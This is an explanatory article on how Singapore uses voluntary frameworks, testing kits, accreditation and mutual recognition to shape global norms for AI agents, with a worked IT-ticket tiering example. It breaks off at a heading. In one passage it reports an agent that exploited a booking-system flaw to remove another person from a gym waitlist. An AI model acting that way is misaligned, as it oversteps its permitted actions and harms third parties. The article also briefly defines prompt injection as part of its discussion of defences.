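# How small governments use voluntary frameworks to shape global norms for AI agents

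## What are voluntary frameworks for AI agents, and who writes them?

A voluntary framework for AI agents is a set of recommendations on how organisations should choose, limit, test and supervise software that acts on their behalf. Governments and standards bodies publish these frameworks, and organisations have no legal duty to follow them. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, launched an early example, the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI (the Agentic Framework), at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026. The ministry's launch statement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), describes it as the first in the world to give enterprises a comprehensive guide to deploying agents. A revised version followed in May, and a guide to testing agents and a first group of accredited testing firms followed in October.

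Singapore is rich, but its market is probably too small to make an American or Chinese AI company redesign a product. It can still publish frameworks that other governments and companies find worth copying.

### What makes a system an agent

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges that there is no consensus on what defines an AI agent. Version 1.5 of its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) uses features that most agents share. On that basis, an AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans and takes actions over several steps towards a goal set by a user.

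An AI agent can carry out tasks that a chatbot would only give advice about. Asked how to get into a full gym class, a chatbot might suggest joining the waitlist and checking again in the evening, while an agent can open the booking site, join the waitlist and take a place when one comes free. An agent in Australia went further, finding a weakness in the booking system and removing somebody else from the waitlist, according to Chee (2026), in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, cited the incident in a speech on 14 October 2026, which AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) also covered. Neither report names the gym or the agent, so the case is only an example, not evidence of how often agents behave this way.

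Chatbots and agents both rely on a language model and written instructions, and sometimes on a stored memory of earlier exchanges. In an agent, the model also plans the steps a task needs and can use tools to search a database, write to a file or make a payment. Protocols (shared conventions for exchanging messages) connect the agent to those tools and to other agents. Some agents have a computer and browser as their main tool, and IMDA notes that these can take any action a person could take by clicking, scrolling and typing.

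The distinction between chatbots and agents isn't always clear, since a chatbot that searches the web also uses a tool. In practice, though, somebody has to act on a chatbot's mistake before it has an effect, while an agent may already have made a mistaken payment.

### Action-space and autonomy

How much an agent can do unsupervised depends on its action-space and its autonomy. Its action-space is the range of actions it can take, which is set by its tools and what it is allowed to do with them. Its autonomy is the degree to which it decides for itself how to reach its goal. Singapore's IMDA refers readers to a World Economic Forum report for this distinction.

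IMDA illustrates autonomy and action-space with a software engineering agent. With little of either, the agent can list the files in a directory but needs approval to read each one, and it cannot change files or access the web. With more autonomy but a small action-space, it can search and read any file to diagnose a fault, but still cannot write to files or access external systems. With a wider action-space but little autonomy, it can browse the web and modify files, but only with a person's approval at each step or by following a fixed procedure. With high levels of both, it can browse the web, write code, run tests and deploy new features and fixes independently.

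The distinction is useful because companies limit the two in different ways. A company shrinks an agent's action-space by removing a tool or making its access read-only. It reduces autonomy by writing tighter instructions or involving people more. IMDA borrows a scale of human involvement from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. At one end, a person reviews every action. Further along, the agent needs approval at significant steps, then only at critical ones, such as deleting a database or making a payment above a set amount. At the other end, the agent needs no approval, and people may audit its actions afterwards.

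Human approval restrains an agent only if the reviewer pays attention, so officials worry about automation bias. MDDI uses the term for people's tendency to trust an automated system too much after it has worked well for a while. A reviewer who has approved two hundred sound proposals may not read the next one closely.

The gym case exposes a weakness in the definition of an agent's action-space. In version 1.0 of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the definition covered the actions an agent "is permitted to take". Version 1.5 changes this to the actions it "can take", but still derives them from the tools the agent is allowed to use and its permissions on those tools. An agent that finds a flaw in somebody else's booking system can do things that nobody could have predicted from a list of its permissions. A company that maps the action-space from its own settings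 will therefore get only a lower bound on what the agent can do.

### Guidance, toolkits, standards and accreditation

People use "framework" loosely for several different instruments. The simplest is guidance, which consists of written recommendations, with reasons and examples, that readers apply using their own judgment. The Agentic Framework is guidance mainly for deployers, the organisations that put agents to use, as distinct from the developers of the underlying models. A bank that runs a customer-service agent on a model from OpenAI or Google is a deployer, whether it built the agent itself or bought it from a vendor.

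A testing toolkit helps a company find out whether a particular system behaves as intended. It supports assurance, the testing and evidence that give others grounds to trust a system. Some toolkits are software, while others are closer to a manual. AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library* describes AI Verify, the oldest of Singapore's toolkits, as both a testing framework and a software toolkit. It describes the Starter Kit for testing applications built on large language models, the text-producing models behind chatbots, as a set of "voluntary guidelines". The October 2026 Starter Kit for Testing Agentic Systems for Safety and Reliability (from here on, the Agent Testing Kit) extends that kit to agents. In press coverage, Chee called it a toolkit and AsiaOne called it a guide.

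A technical standard sets out requirements or methods precisely enough for different organisations to apply them in the same way, and it is developed through a formal process that no single government controls. In April 2026, Singapore put forward ISO/IEC 42119-8, a proposed international standard on benchmarking (scoring systems on set tasks) and red teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its failures). EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) says that the proposal builds on Singapore's own toolkits, and that more than 35 national bodies were due to attend the meeting where it would be discussed. The proposal covers generative AI in general, so it is not yet a standard for agents.

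Standards can acquire legal weight. In the European Union, once the Official Journal cites a harmonised standard, a type of European technical standard, anyone who follows it is presumed to comply with the law. When two documents without that status overlap, their publishers sometimes produce a crosswalk, a table that matches the requirements of one with those of the other. AI Verify Foundation offers crosswalks from AI Verify to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and to the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST.

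Accreditation is formal recognition that a testing firm is competent to carry out certain tests. It applies to the firm, so an agent does not become accredited when the firm tests it. Under the terms of AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, accreditation lasts 12 months, covers a defined scope of risks and does not guarantee that a tested system is safe. Nor does a test result extend to changes the owner makes later. The programme page, written before the scheme opened, gives the language-model Starter Kit as an example of the standard for assessing applicants. Accreditation alone therefore does not show that a firm is competent to test agents, and a buyer would have to check its scope. AsiaOne reports Ng Cher Pong saying that accreditation recognises specific competencies and that no firm should be taken for a tester of every type of system.

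A foreign customer or regulator may not trust a tester that Singapore has accredited. Countries usually address this through mutual recognition agreements, in which each accepts the other's tests or labels as equal to its own.

### Soft law and small jurisdictions

On their own, all four instruments are soft law, meaning guidance, codes and standards that no court or regulator enforces directly. A deployer that ignores the Agentic Framework, for example, does not break any law by doing so. A binding regime, such as the EU AI Act, is law or regulation with penalties for breach. Soft law can still become binding if a customer writes a voluntary standard into a contract or a legislature copies guidance into a statute.

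Large governments also write soft law, but they can use binding rules instead, because a company that refuses to comply risks losing their customers. A small jurisdiction is a government whose home market is too small for the threat of exclusion to make global firms change their products. The definition depends on market power, so a wealthy and technically capable state can still qualify.

Singapore easily counts as small. It had 6.21 million people in June 2026 (Ng, 2026, *S’pore population rises 1.6% to 6.21 million, driven by construction workers*). The EU had about 73 times as many, with 452 million in January 2026 (Eurostat, cited in Thomas, 2026, *Where is the EU's population growing the most?*). The United States had about 55 times as many, with an estimated 341.8 million in July 2025 (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026, *U.S. Population Growth Slows Due to Historic Decline in Net International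 Migration*).

Economic output is probably the better guide to what a seller of business software would lose by leaving a market. Singapore's was about US$604 billion in 2025, according to the World Bank's *Gross Domestic Product for Singapore*. The EU's was about $21.2 trillion, according to Trading Economics' *European Union*, which relays World Bank data, and the American figure is about $30.8 trillion, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product*. Although Singapore produces roughly twice as much per person as the EU, the EU's economy is about 35 times as large as Singapore's, and the American economy is about 51 times as large.

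### The Singapore bodies

Seven public bodies recur in the story:

- The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) sets digital policy and answers for the frameworks in parliament.
- IMDA, an agency under the ministry, promotes and regulates the digital and media industries and wrote the Agentic Framework.
- The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, develops testing tools with companies and accredits testers.
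- The Cyber Security Agency (CSA) protects national networks and has drafted guidance on securing AI agents.
- The Government Technology Agency (GovTech) builds digital services for the state and has its own risk framework for agents.
- The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) is the central bank and financial regulator, with power to bind the banks and insurers it supervises.
- The AI Safety Institute tests and evaluates AI models for safety risks.

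CSA and GovTech can draw on their experience developing and running AI tests for government agencies, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks*. The foundation is a subsidiary of IMDA, as the introduction to its *Testing Real-World Generative AI systems* (2025) states. IMDA and its subsidiary therefore write the guidance, develop the tests and decide which firms are fit to carry them out.

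Companies also contribute to the drafting. IMDA reports that more than 60 gave feedback between versions 1.0 and 1.5, and Chee reports that it consulted more than 20 deployers and testers on the Agent Testing Kit, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Singtel. Some firms have more than one role. The co-chief executive of Resaro, a testing firm, praised the Agentic Framework in MDDI's launch statement in January, and in October Resaro was one of the first five accredited testers, along with PwC, Knovel Engineering, AIDX Tech and Vulcan. PwC and Knovel had supplied or contributed to case studies for version 1.5. None of this suggests favouritism, since few firms know how to test AI and an agency has good reason to consult them. But their praise is not independent evidence that the framework works.

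### The sequence of instruments

Singapore's work on agents extends a series of model frameworks that began in 2019. MDDI dates the original framework to 2020, but that is the year of its second edition.

| Date | Instrument | Kind | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | Model AI Governance Framework, first edition | Guidance | AI in general |
| January 2020 | Model AI Governance Framework, second edition | Guidance | AI in general |
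| May 2022 | AI Verify | Testing toolkit | AI in general |
| May 2024 | Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI | Guidance | Generative AI |
| January 2026 | Agentic Framework, version 1.0 | Guidance | AI agents |
| May 2026 | Agentic Framework, version 1.5 | Guidance | AI agents |
| October 2026 | Agent Testing Kit | Testing toolkit | AI agents |

The intervals between releases have shortened. The framework for generative AI came four years after the second edition of the general framework, whereas IMDA revised the Agentic Framework after four months. It then made further changes to the revised version, 1.5, on 5 June, about two weeks after publishing it. More revision is likely. CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026) reported that Senior Minister of State Tan Kiat How said on 7 October 2026, a week before the Agent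 Testing Kit appeared, that the government was reviewing and strengthening its frameworks for increasingly autonomous agents.

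## How can a small government influence rules beyond its borders?

Governments with large markets can export their rules without treaties or the cooperation of other states. *The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) describes how the European Union does this. A company that has to meet EU rules to sell in Europe often finds it cheaper to follow them everywhere than to make separate versions. It may then press its own government for similar rules, so that domestic rivals bear the same costs. *Anu Bradford, The Brussels Effect* (Patrin, 2021), a review of Bradford's later book, recounts the reviewer's regular trips to Japan as a consultant to brief manufacturers on new EU legislation.

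Bradford sets five conditions for the effect. Singapore clearly fails the one that matters most.

| Condition | Why it matters | Does Singapore meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Large market | Leaving costs a company more than complying | No |
| Regulatory capacity | The state can write detailed rules and punish breaches | Yes |
| Strict rules | A product that meets the strictest rules usually meets the others | It could, but it has chosen voluntary guidance for agents |
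| Targets that cannot easily move | Consumers stay where they are, while capital can leave | Partly, since a multinational can run its agents from another office |
| Products not worth splitting by market | One global version is cheaper than several | This depends on the product |

A small jurisdiction is at a disadvantage when companies can't cheaply make a separate version of a product for each market. A company in that position will change the version it sells everywhere to meet Europe's rules, but it may stop selling in Singapore rather than do the same. A small market can still impose a rule that costs very little to meet, as Singapore has done with Wi-Fi routers.

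Some critics regard the EU's power as coercion. *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, objects that the EU uses access to its market to spread rules among people who had no say in them. That objection hardly applies to a small government. Other governments and companies can ignore what it writes, so it has to give them a reason to use its frameworks.

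### Routes that do not depend on market size

Publishing first is probably the easiest way for a small government to influence rules elsewhere. Officials in other countries who have to write guidance on agents will look for an existing text, because borrowing its definitions and structure saves work. If several governments borrow from the same text, companies start to organise their compliance around it, which gives other governments a reason to stay compatible. That may be why MDDI stressed that the Agentic Framework was the first of its kind.

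Political scientists use the term "norm entrepreneurs" for those who promote a new standard of behaviour. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink argued that norm entrepreneurs begin by persuading governments one at a time. Once about a third of states have adopted a norm, it may reach a tipping point, after which other states follow mainly because they want to look legitimate. Finally, people take the norm for granted. A norm fails without the support of certain states, which for AI agents are surely the United States and China, where the leading developers are. However, Finnemore and Sikkink drew on women's suffrage and the laws of war, and guidance on software permissions lacks the moral appeal of those causes.

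*The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008), a study of anti-smoking laws in American cities, distinguishes four ways policies spread: governments learn from earlier adopters, imitate them, compete with them economically or yield to coercion. Two governments can also write similar rules independently, because they face the same problem or consult the same source. Because resemblance alone proves little, influence is easy to overstate, and a claim of it needs a traceable link such as borrowed text.

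Free tools can spread a government's approach through the companies that use them. A firm that has no method for testing an agent can adopt one that a government has already paid for. The Agent Testing Kit, for example, offers a four-step method, according to Telecompaper's *Singapore launches AI testing framework and cyber resilience taskforce*. Staff learn to report results in the method's terms, and customers may begin to ask other suppliers for the same report. A foreign regulator would then find local firms already using the method. This influence is limited because firms can easily drop a free tool, and large AI developers have their own.

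A small state can also bring together parties that would be reluctant to attend a meeting hosted by a rival. The host chooses the agenda and the guests, and often writes the first draft of any agreement they sign. In October 2026, CSA and Google ran an exercise for policymakers, critical infrastructure operators and AI safety experts on the security of AI agents, according to CSA's *Press Releases*. Such meetings produce shared language more easily than commitments.

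International standards bodies give a small country more formal weight. In the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), each participating national body has one vote, whatever the size of the country's economy. A country that brings a finished draft and supplies people to edit it can shape the result. The standard may then enter national law, because the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade generally requires members to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards. The agreement covers goods, so it probably helps a standard for cameras more than one for an agent sold as an online service.

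Under mutual recognition, a manufacturer tests a product once and sells it in two countries, which gives companies a commercial reason to seek the small country's label. In June 2026, Singapore announced a road map that Deputy Prime Minister Gan said aimed to let other markets accept "assurance earned in one market" (Tan, 2026, *Singapore announces new road map to improve standards and conformance capabilities, partnerships*).

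To lead its region, a small government needs more expertise than its neighbours have. A ministry with few specialists in a neighbouring country can adapt Singapore's text and send its officials to Singapore for training. If enough neighbours do so, the text can become the basis of a regional document that covers a much larger market. In October 2026, Singapore committed a further S$30 million over five years to cybersecurity training and cooperation in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), partly to address risks related to AI.

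All these routes produce soft law, at least at first. *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), by Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, calls arrangements between states soft when the obligations are weak, the wording is imprecise or no outside body has authority to interpret it. It explains that states agree to such arrangements more readily because they give up less control and can adjust as they learn, and that soft law makes compromise easier between strong and weak states. The same features also make soft agreements easy to sign and then neglect.

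### A precedent: Singapore's label for connected devices

Singapore has already taken one largely voluntary scheme from a domestic launch to an international standard. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) launched the Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme on 7 October 2020, according to its *CLS(IoT) Updates*. The scheme rates the security of connected consumer devices such as routers, cameras and smart lights.

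The label has four levels. Level 1 requires no universal default password, a policy for handling reports of vulnerabilities, and software updates. Level 2 currently adds all the mandatory requirements of ETSI EN 303 645, a European standard for consumer devices. At Level 3, the manufacturer must also design for security from the start, and an approved laboratory examines the device's software. At Level 4, the laboratory tries to break into the device.

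CSA waived application fees for the first year. Even so, the first four labelled products all came from three local brands, Aztech, HomeAuto Solutions and Prolink (The Straits Times, *3 Singapore smart home hub, Wi-Fi router brands carry new cyber-security label*, 2020), and global manufacturers joined later.

For home routers, the plan for compulsory rules came before the voluntary label, although people sometimes describe the scheme as a voluntary measure that later became law. In March 2020, seven months before the label's launch, IMDA announced that it would set minimum security requirements for home routers (IMDA, 2020). It published the requirements on 12 October, five days after the launch, and they took effect on 13 April 2021. Shops could keep selling previously approved models until 12 October 2021. A router that met the requirements qualified for Level 1, so the lowest tier was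 compulsory for routers almost from the start.

A small market could require a unique password on each router because setting one costs a manufacturer little. Japan had also introduced similar requirements in April 2020, so some firms would have had to make the changes anyway.

The next step better fits the usual pattern of a voluntary standard becoming compulsory. Manufacturers had been able to apply for Level 2 voluntarily for years before the government decided to require it for routers. The reason, according to MDDI's *Government to Raise Cybersecurity Labelling Requirements for Residential Routers (Factsheet)* (2026), is that Level 1 does not protect against attacks that exploit weak encryption, authentication or storage. In June 2026, IMDA's *Security Requirements for Residential Gateways* (2026) added Level 2 to the binding specification, and MDDI expects the change to take effect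 by the end of 2027. CSA is also considering requiring Level 2 for internet-connected cameras, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Singapore outlines wholistic plan to strengthen cybersecurity framework*.

### Recognition abroad

Finland became Singapore's first partner in October 2021. In *Speech by Mr David Koh, Commissioner of Cybersecurity* (2021), Koh described the two countries as the first to develop such labels and acknowledged that their schemes were not identical. Each country agreed to treat Finland's label and Singapore's Level 3 as equal, according to CSA's *CSA Pushes Ahead with Efforts to Improve IOT Security* (2021). By the time Germany signed its own arrangement with Singapore a year later, eight lighting products and sports watches from Signify and Polar had gained Singapore's label through the Finnish arrangement, and seven ASUS routers had gained Finland's, according to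 CSA's *Singapore and Germany Sign Mutual Recognition Arrangement on Cybersecurity Labels* (2022).

South Korea followed, and CSA's *Singapore Signs Mutual Recognition Arrangements with Republic of Korea and Germany* (2024) also covers an extension of the German arrangement to home routers. The British agreement went further by linking a largely voluntary label to another country's binding law. Under the terms in CSA's *Singapore Signs MOU with the United Kingdom on Cooperation on Mutual Recognition* (2025), a consumer device with any level of Singapore's label counts as compliant with Britain's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act. The UK government (2025) confirms that the manufacturer no longer needs a separate British statement of compliance.

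Japan became Singapore's fifth partner in recognizing IoT cybersecurity labels, according to Digital Watch's *Singapore and Japan launch mutual recognition of IoT cybersecurity labels* (2026). The recognition is only partial. IPA's *Regarding Mutual Recognition Application for Singapore CLS & JC-STAR*, from the Japanese agency that handles applications, explains that Singapore's label meets only some of the criteria for Japan's lowest tier, so a manufacturer can skip the overlapping items on the checklist but has to complete the rest.

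| Partner | Date | What Singapore's label counts for | Scale of the scheme at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | Signed 6 October 2021 | Level 3 equalled the Finnish label, which ended on 31 July 2025 | Over 100 applications |
| Germany | Signed 20 October 2022, extended 16 October 2024 | Level 2 and above equal the German label | Over 200 products labelled in 2022 |
| South Korea | In force 1 January 2025 | Level 3 and above equal the Korean "Basic" level | Over 500 products labelled by October 2024 |
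| United Kingdom | In force 1 January 2026 | Any level meets the British Act | Over 800 products labelled by October 2025 |
| Japan | In force 1 June 2026 | Any level partly meets the lowest Japanese tier | Applications for over 1,000 products |

MDDI counted 870 labelled products by mid-February 2026. This cumulative total overstates voluntary take-up because it includes routers that could not legally be sold without a label. CSA's *CLS(IoT) Product List* had only 516 entries, the newest dated 13 February 2026. The difference is probably due to expired labels, since recent ones last three years.

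### From a national label to an international standard

In October 2021 CSA and the Singapore Standards Council turned the scheme's design into a national standard, TR 91, intended for manufacturers and governments abroad. Four years later, ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 27404, a framework for countries that want to set up a labelling programme for consumer devices. IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27404* (2026), a commentary, identifies TR 91 as the standard's "donor content", with editorial changes to fit ISO's style. Research on diffusion calls for traceable links like this one, which is the best evidence that Singapore influenced rules beyond its borders.

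The security requirements behind Singapore's label originated elsewhere. Finland's communications agency, Traficom, introduced a label in 2019 and helped to draft the European standard. Finland's cybersecurity centre, NCSC-FI, has pointed out that Singapore's scheme came shortly after Finland's and relies on the same standard. The UK government's *UK setting global benchmark on cyber standards, boosting growth and protecting consumers* also presents the agreement with Singapore as a case of other countries adopting British minimum protections. Singapore contributed the multi-level design and the text on how to run and compare labels, so it influenced how governments certify secure devices more than what they count as secure.

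CSA no longer sees country-by-country deals as enough. In an interview with Cybersecurity Magazine, one of its officials called them "short-term solutions" and said letting them multiply was unsustainable. Five schemes need ten pairwise agreements for full mutual recognition, and ten schemes need 45. Singapore therefore hosted the first meeting of the Global Cybersecurity Labelling Initiative in October 2025, which brought together agencies from eleven countries, according to CSA's *Joint Statement on the Global Cybersecurity Labelling Initiative* (2025). The European Commission has since joined, and its *Joint Statement on the Global Cybersecurity Labelling Initiative (GCLI)* (2026) lists neither the United States nor China as a member. Singapore has brought together like-minded governments in this field, but not the main rivals, and eleven countries are far short of Finnemore and Sikkink's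 threshold of a third of all states.

A small country's label can become redundant when a large market regulates. Binding EU security rules for wireless devices took effect on 1 August 2025, as Traficom had warned manufacturers, and Finland's label ended the day before. CSA's notice gives no reason for the closure, but the timing suggests that the law had made the label redundant. Unlike Finland, Singapore cannot help write European rules from inside the EU, and its label may matter less to manufacturers selling in Germany once the broader Cyber Resilience Act applies in full, which Traficom dates to 11 December 2027.

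It is much less clear whether the label has made devices safer, and nobody has yet shown that the scheme reduced infections. The CSA official told Cybersecurity Magazine that the agency tracks the number of labelled products, movement to higher levels, consumer awareness and infected devices. An operation against a global botnet, a network of hijacked devices, had found about 2,700 infected devices in Singapore, and the official hoped that number would fall as labels spread.

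### Do small states write light rules to attract business?

Small states have a motive to regulate companies lightly because they compete for investment and regional headquarters. A government that cannot force global firms to change may prefer to please them. IMDA describes its role as protecting consumers "while fostering a pro-business environment". Guidance that carries no penalty lets a company claim good governance with little effort. If other governments copy the guidance to stay competitive, they spread weak rules, and a legislature under pressure to act can point to the guidance instead of passing a law.

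Parts of the labelling scheme fit this description. CSA let manufacturers declare their own compliance at the two lower levels. On ITU's *Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme*, a page for a United Nations technology prize, CSA describes a low barrier to entry followed by a gradual nudge towards higher security.

Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA) did tighten its voluntary cybersecurity label over time. It raised the requirements for Levels 2 and 3 in October 2022. Since April 2025 an approved laboratory has had to review applications even for Levels 1 and 2, although CSA cut its own fees for Levels 2 to 4 at the same time. Routers will soon have to meet a higher minimum. Mutual recognition also discourages weak rules, because manufacturers gain nothing abroad from a label that foreign regulators distrust. A small state that wants its label accepted abroad therefore has to satisfy its strictest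 partners. Germany does not accept Level 1, and South Korea accepts nothing below Level 3.

This is a good answer for devices but only a partial one for agents. For devices, most of the pressure came from foreign agencies that could compare Singapore's requirements with their own, and from a regulator prepared to make one tier compulsory. The Agentic Framework has no binding tier. Router manufacturers mostly ship products into Singapore from elsewhere, whereas the banks and technology firms that deploy agents are employers Singapore wants to attract and keep. The suspicion that Singapore favors light rules is therefore harder to dismiss for agents, and the test will be whether it ever asks those firms to do something they would rather not do.

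### Why an agent is harder to label than a device

A router does roughly the same job throughout the life of its CSA label, even as the manufacturer updates its software, and an assessor can check whether two units share a default password. But an agent can change the week after a test, when the deployer connects a new tool or the developer replaces the underlying model. The actions available to the same agent also differ between the companies that install it. Even when nothing has changed, an agent may handle a request well once and badly the next time, so a tester has to estimate how often it fails.

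In 2022, the German arrangement excluded computers, smartphones and tablets because people can run any application on them "without a predefined purpose". This distinction is awkward for agents, because an agent with a browser and permission to write code is closer to those products than to a smart light bulb.

The slow pace of standardization is also a problem. ISO/IEC 27404 was published five years after the label's launch, while IMDA revised its guidance on agents after four months. CSA and its partners could also compare their labels because most of the labels drew on one European standard, and agents have no settled equivalent.

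*Singapore taking first steps on 'nutrition label' for AI apps* (Goh, 2026) reports plans for a voluntary roll-out of the labels and talks with ASEAN. A similar label for AI agents would have to cover a single configuration and lapse whenever that configuration changed. The alternative is to assess how a deployer tests and supervises its agents, since these practices change more slowly than the agents do.

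## What does Singapore's framework tell a company to do?

The Agentic Framework gives companies that deploy an agent four tasks: assess and limit the risks before the agent goes live, keep people accountable for what it does, build technical controls, and prepare the people who will use it. IMDA intends these tasks to form a cycle, so a company that spots an anomaly after launch should go back to its risk assessment and perhaps narrow what the agent can do. Most of the advice uses phrases such as "should consider", "could" and "can include".

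### Assessing the risk

A company first has to ask whether a task suits an agent, since software that follows fixed rules does some jobs better. IMDA judges risk by how bad a failure would be (impact) and how probable it is (likelihood), and lists five factors for each.

| Factor | Affects | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | Impact | Summarising internal meetings | Carrying out financial transactions |
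| Sensitive data | Impact | Public information only | Customers' personal data, especially if the agent remembers it between sessions |
| Access to external systems | Impact | Internal or sealed-off tools | Sending data to outside services |
| Scope of actions | Impact | Reading a database | Changing it, or operating any website |
| Reversibility | Impact | Scheduling a meeting | Emailing outsiders or entering a contract |
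| Autonomy | Likelihood | Following a set procedure | Choosing every step |
| Task complexity | Likelihood | Picking action points out of a transcript | Applying a nuanced data-sharing policy |
| Exposure to external systems | Likelihood | Reading a knowledge base that trusted staff maintain | Reading the open web |
| Third-party agents | Likelihood | An agent built in-house | A vendor's agent that the company can't fully inspect |
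| System complexity | Likelihood | One agent working in sequence | Several agents handing work to each other |

External systems appear twice because the connection is risky in both directions. An agent that sends data to an outside service may leak information or overload the service with requests. An agent that reads the web may come across text that an attacker has planted to look like instructions, known as prompt injection.

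IMDA gives the factors no weights, so a company has to decide whether one bad answer outweighs nine good ones. For deliberate attacks, IMDA recommends two methods that are more exact. Threat modelling means working out the steps an attacker would take, and taint tracing means following untrusted data through the system to see where it could end up.

### How Dayos sorted its IT tickets

The clearest worked example comes from Dayos, an automation company headquartered in Singapore. Dayos replaced its ServiceNow ticketing system with an agent that reads every internal IT request, assesses how urgent and complex it is, and either resolves it or passes it to a person. The switch took 45 days and cut licensing costs by $121,000 a year, according to IMDA's published case study.

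Before launch, Dayos scored each type of ticket on three questions:

- **Severity:** If the agent gets this wrong, how bad is it?
- **Reversibility:** Can the company undo the action?
- **Feasibility of oversight:** Is it realistic for a person to review each step?

The scores placed each type of ticket in a tier, and the tier determined how much the agent could do alone.

| Tier | Share of tickets | Severity and reversibility | Examples | What the agent does |
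|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Low, fully reversible | Password resets, access requests, status enquiries | Resolves the ticket |
| 2 | 30% | Moderate, partly reversible | Failed connections between systems, updates to the chart of accounts | Diagnoses and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 3 | 10% | High, hard to reverse | Production deployments, security changes, permission changes | Nothing |

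In Tier 1, the agent proposes a solution and the employee who raised the ticket confirms or disputes it. No engineer takes part, but the agent records its reasoning and a confidence score, and a reviewer audits a sample biweekly. In Tier 2, the agent checks logs, queries the connected systems and writes up the probable cause before an engineer decides. Dayos may use the agent for parts of Tier 3 after testing better safeguards.

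Sorting by type of ticket works better than rating the agent as a whole. If Dayos had chosen a single level of autonomy, that level would have been too high for production deployments or too low for password resets.

The boundary between tiers is less convincing. Access requests are in Tier 1 and permission changes are in Tier 3, yet both alter what somebody can see. Dayos regards every Tier 1 action as reversible. It can revoke access it granted by mistake, but it can't recall a file that somebody has already copied. The employee who asked for the access also confirms the agent's proposal, so the confirmation is a weak check on a dishonest request.

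Dayos also doesn't give its scores, explain how the three answers combine into a tier, or report how often the agent made mistakes. The case shows how one company reasoned about risk, but not whether the tiers were right.

### Sorting a refund agent the same way

Suppose an online retailer wants an agent to handle refunds. The agent will read customers' messages, look up orders and send money back. Following Dayos, the retailer sorts the requests:

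| Request | Severity | Reversibility | Can a person review each one? | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the status of a refund | Low | Full | Not at this volume | 1 |
| Open a return | Low | Full, since staff can cancel it | Not at this volume | 1 |
| Refund an ordinary purchase to the original card | Low to moderate | Limited | Yes, from a short summary | 2 |
| Refund a very large sum, or pay a different account | High | Limited | Yes, but only after an investigation | 3 |

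Small refunds are difficult to assign to a tier. A $15 loss is minor, which suggests Tier 1, but IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions that may need human approval. Dayos assumes in its tiers that severe mistakes are also the hardest to undo, which isn't true of small refunds. Tier 2 is the cautious choice, though a busy retailer may not have the staff for it.

The retailer could make small refunds reversible enough for Tier 1 by holding each one for a day before paying, so that staff can cancel mistakes. Or it could offer store credit instead, which it can withdraw until the customer spends it.

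Dayos's questions cover only one mistake at a time, but an agent can repeat a mistake very quickly, and 2,000 wrong refunds of $15 would cost $30,000. They also leave out how likely a mistake is. Unlike Dayos's agent, which takes requests from colleagues, a refund agent takes them from strangers, some of whom will try to talk it into paying. The retailer should therefore set limits in the payment system itself, such as one refund per order, no refund above the purchase price, and a cap on the daily total.

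### Least privilege

Once a company has chosen a task, it should give the agent only the tools and data the task requires. Security specialists call this least privilege. In IMDA's example, a coding assistant that already has up-to-date software documentation may not need to search the web. A company can also divide agents by function, so that an IT helpdesk agent cannot access personnel records.

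IMDA suggests that companies limit an agent's autonomy with standard operating procedures, much as they do for staff. It also advises them to plan how they would take a faulty agent offline, and to use a sealed environment with little network access for risky work such as executing code.

### Agent identity and delegated authority

When an agent deletes a customer record, the company needs to know which agent did it and on whose behalf. Existing login systems are bad at this because they mostly assume one person with fixed permissions. An agent may work for several people who have different permissions, or create sub-agents and give them part of the job. IMDA acknowledges that nobody has fully solved these problems and offers interim practices:

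- Each agent has its own identity, which other systems can verify cryptographically.
- The identity points to a supervising agent, a person or a department that answers for the agent.
- Records show whether the agent acted independently or for a particular user.
- A central system issues and tracks all identities, so that the company can find and remove agents it no longer needs.
- Permissions are narrow, expire after a set time or session, and generally can't pass from one agent to another.
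- A person can't give an agent more authority than they have themselves.

The last rule stops an employee who has no access to salary data from getting it through an agent. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, applies a strict version of delegated authority to its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that sets which records the agent may use and the most it may transfer, and secure hardware blocks anything else.

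The rule against passing on permissions is harder to apply when one agent supervises others. Presumably the central system would have to issue each sub-agent its own permissions, but IMDA doesn't explain how.

Outsiders sometimes describe these practices as stricter than they are. In January, IMDA listed agent identity as a best practice that organisations "should consider", and it did not add cryptographic verification until May. Yet *Trust Without Trusting* (2026), a paper proposing a trust protocol for agents, states that the January framework "requires" each agent to carry a verifiable digital identity.

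Singapore hasn't settled on a system for identifying agents across organisations. In November, Tin Pei Ling, a member of parliament, proposed a registry where different parties could verify an agent's identity and authority. Senior Minister of State Jasmin Lau supported the aim but left open whether the country would need a national registry, according to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026). IMDA is exploring with Google, Cloudflare and others whether the internet's domain name system could be used to identify agents. MAS is developing a way to check an agent's identity and authority before a financial transaction, and GovTech is building an internal registry of government agents and the officers responsible for them.

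### Who answers for the agent

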